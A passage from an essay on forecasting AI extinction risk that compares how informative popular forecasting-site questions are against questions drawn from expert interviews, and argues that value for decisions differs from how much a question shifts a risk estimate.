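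For each question, a forecaster estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these estimates, the researchers calculated how much the forecaster should expect to learn about extinction, as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. An event that would greatly alarm someone gets a low score if they think it almost certainly won't happen.

Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions with later deadlines, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

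Six of the ten popular questions asked whether AI would have some ability by a given date.

| Popular question | What it is about | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment? | Alignment | 0.28% |
| Will AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030? | Ability by a date | 0.27% |
| Will copying a human brain be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | Design | 0.23% |
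| Will a machine match human experts in a broad exam before 2040? | Ability by a date | 0.14% |
| Will the United States limit computing capacity before 2050? | Policy | 0.13% |
| Will Americans consider AI a greater existential risk than climate change by the end of 2028? | Public opinion | 0.12% |
| Will AI answer questions reliably about a novel before 2030? | Ability by a date | 0.05% |
| Will robot footballers achieve the RoboCup organisation's ultimate goal before 2050? | Ability by a date | 0.02% |
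| Will AI make a high-quality full-length film from a prompt in 2028? | Ability by a date | 0.00% |
| Will a language model beat a top chess grandmaster by 2028? | Ability by a date | 0.00% |

The six questions about abilities averaged 0.08%, and the other four averaged 0.19%. A question from the interviews about whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective scored 6.34%. Another, about AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, scored 3.55%.

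This supports critics who think people forecast the wrong things, but it is weak evidence against forecasting AGI itself. Only the question about matching human experts comes close to asking about AGI. McCaslin and colleagues also left out every question that couldn't be answered yes or no, which excluded the usual timeline question, "When will AGI arrive?" Forecasting sites aim for accurate predictions, so a method designed to find the questions most informative about extinction ought to find better ones.

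The ratings were also unstable. One forecaster gave the question about voting, travel and money a score of 25%, after giving it 1.8% in a quicker survey two months earlier. Without the 25% score, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. A question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years scored 1.68%, six times as high as any of the six popular questions about abilities, but everyone had scored it at zero in the earlier survey.

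The eight forecasters were also sceptics, who on average gave about a 0.25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers separately surveyed concerned experts, who on average gave a 17% chance. Four of these experts rated the question about matching human experts before 2040 and gave it an average score of 4.19%, about 30 times the forecasters' score. The question ranked third among the six with later deadlines that the experts rated, ahead of one about AI systems that seek power. People who already worry about AI may therefore learn much more from timelines than people who don't.

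The choice of forecasters probably matters even among those with good records. Sempere (2023) notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that members of the author's own forecasting group expected more technological change from AI than did the forecasters the institute chose for its survey on existential risk. A different group of eight forecasters might have considered the popular questions more useful.

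McCaslin and colleagues also come closest to counting what people pay attention to. They sorted 265 AI questions from forecasting sites by subject and found that 72% concerned AI's abilities or investment in AI, compared with 59% of the questions from their interviews. The difference was larger for harm caused by AI, which came up in 10% of the forecasting-site questions and a third of the interview questions. The experts they interviewed also considered abilities and investment important, but wanted to know more about what AI might do to people.

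### A change of belief and a change of plan

Both studies measured how much the answer to a question would change someone's estimate of the danger from AI. But a person deciding what to do needs to know whether the answer would change which action is best, and an answer can change the estimate a lot without changing the best action.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes a hypothetical forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her 3% estimate would stay the same whether or not that happened, so the cyberattack question has zero value for estimating that risk. But if Eve ran a hospital, knowing that such an attack was coming could be very valuable, because she could protect her patients.

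Information can also change a belief without changing a decision. In the earlier example, a government should race a rival to AGI only if the risk without racing is below 20%. Suppose it estimates that risk at 10% and can pay to answer one of two questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible new estimates | 2% or 18%, equally likely | 28% (one chance in ten) or 8% |
| Average change in the estimate | 8 points | 3.6 points |
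| Chance of changing the decision | 0% | 10% |
| Value of the answer | 0 | 0.8 points of risk |

Question A would score higher in the institute's studies, but the government should choose B. If the risk is 28%, racing would add 28 points of risk and avoid a loss equivalent to 20 points, so not racing would save the government 8 points. There is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 28%, so the answer is worth 0.8 points on average.

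Neither study can therefore settle whether timelines deserve the attention they get. An expert's question about AI and voting might reveal much more about extinction than a question about when AGI will arrive, but the arrival question could still be the one that helps a funder decide how quickly to spend.

Sempere thinks that forecasts are more valuable when someone commissions them to inform a specific decision, and that most current forecasting is not tied to one. Rosenberg has reached a similar view from working with governments and companies. He says the forecasts they find most helpful are often about what a policy would achieve, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks.
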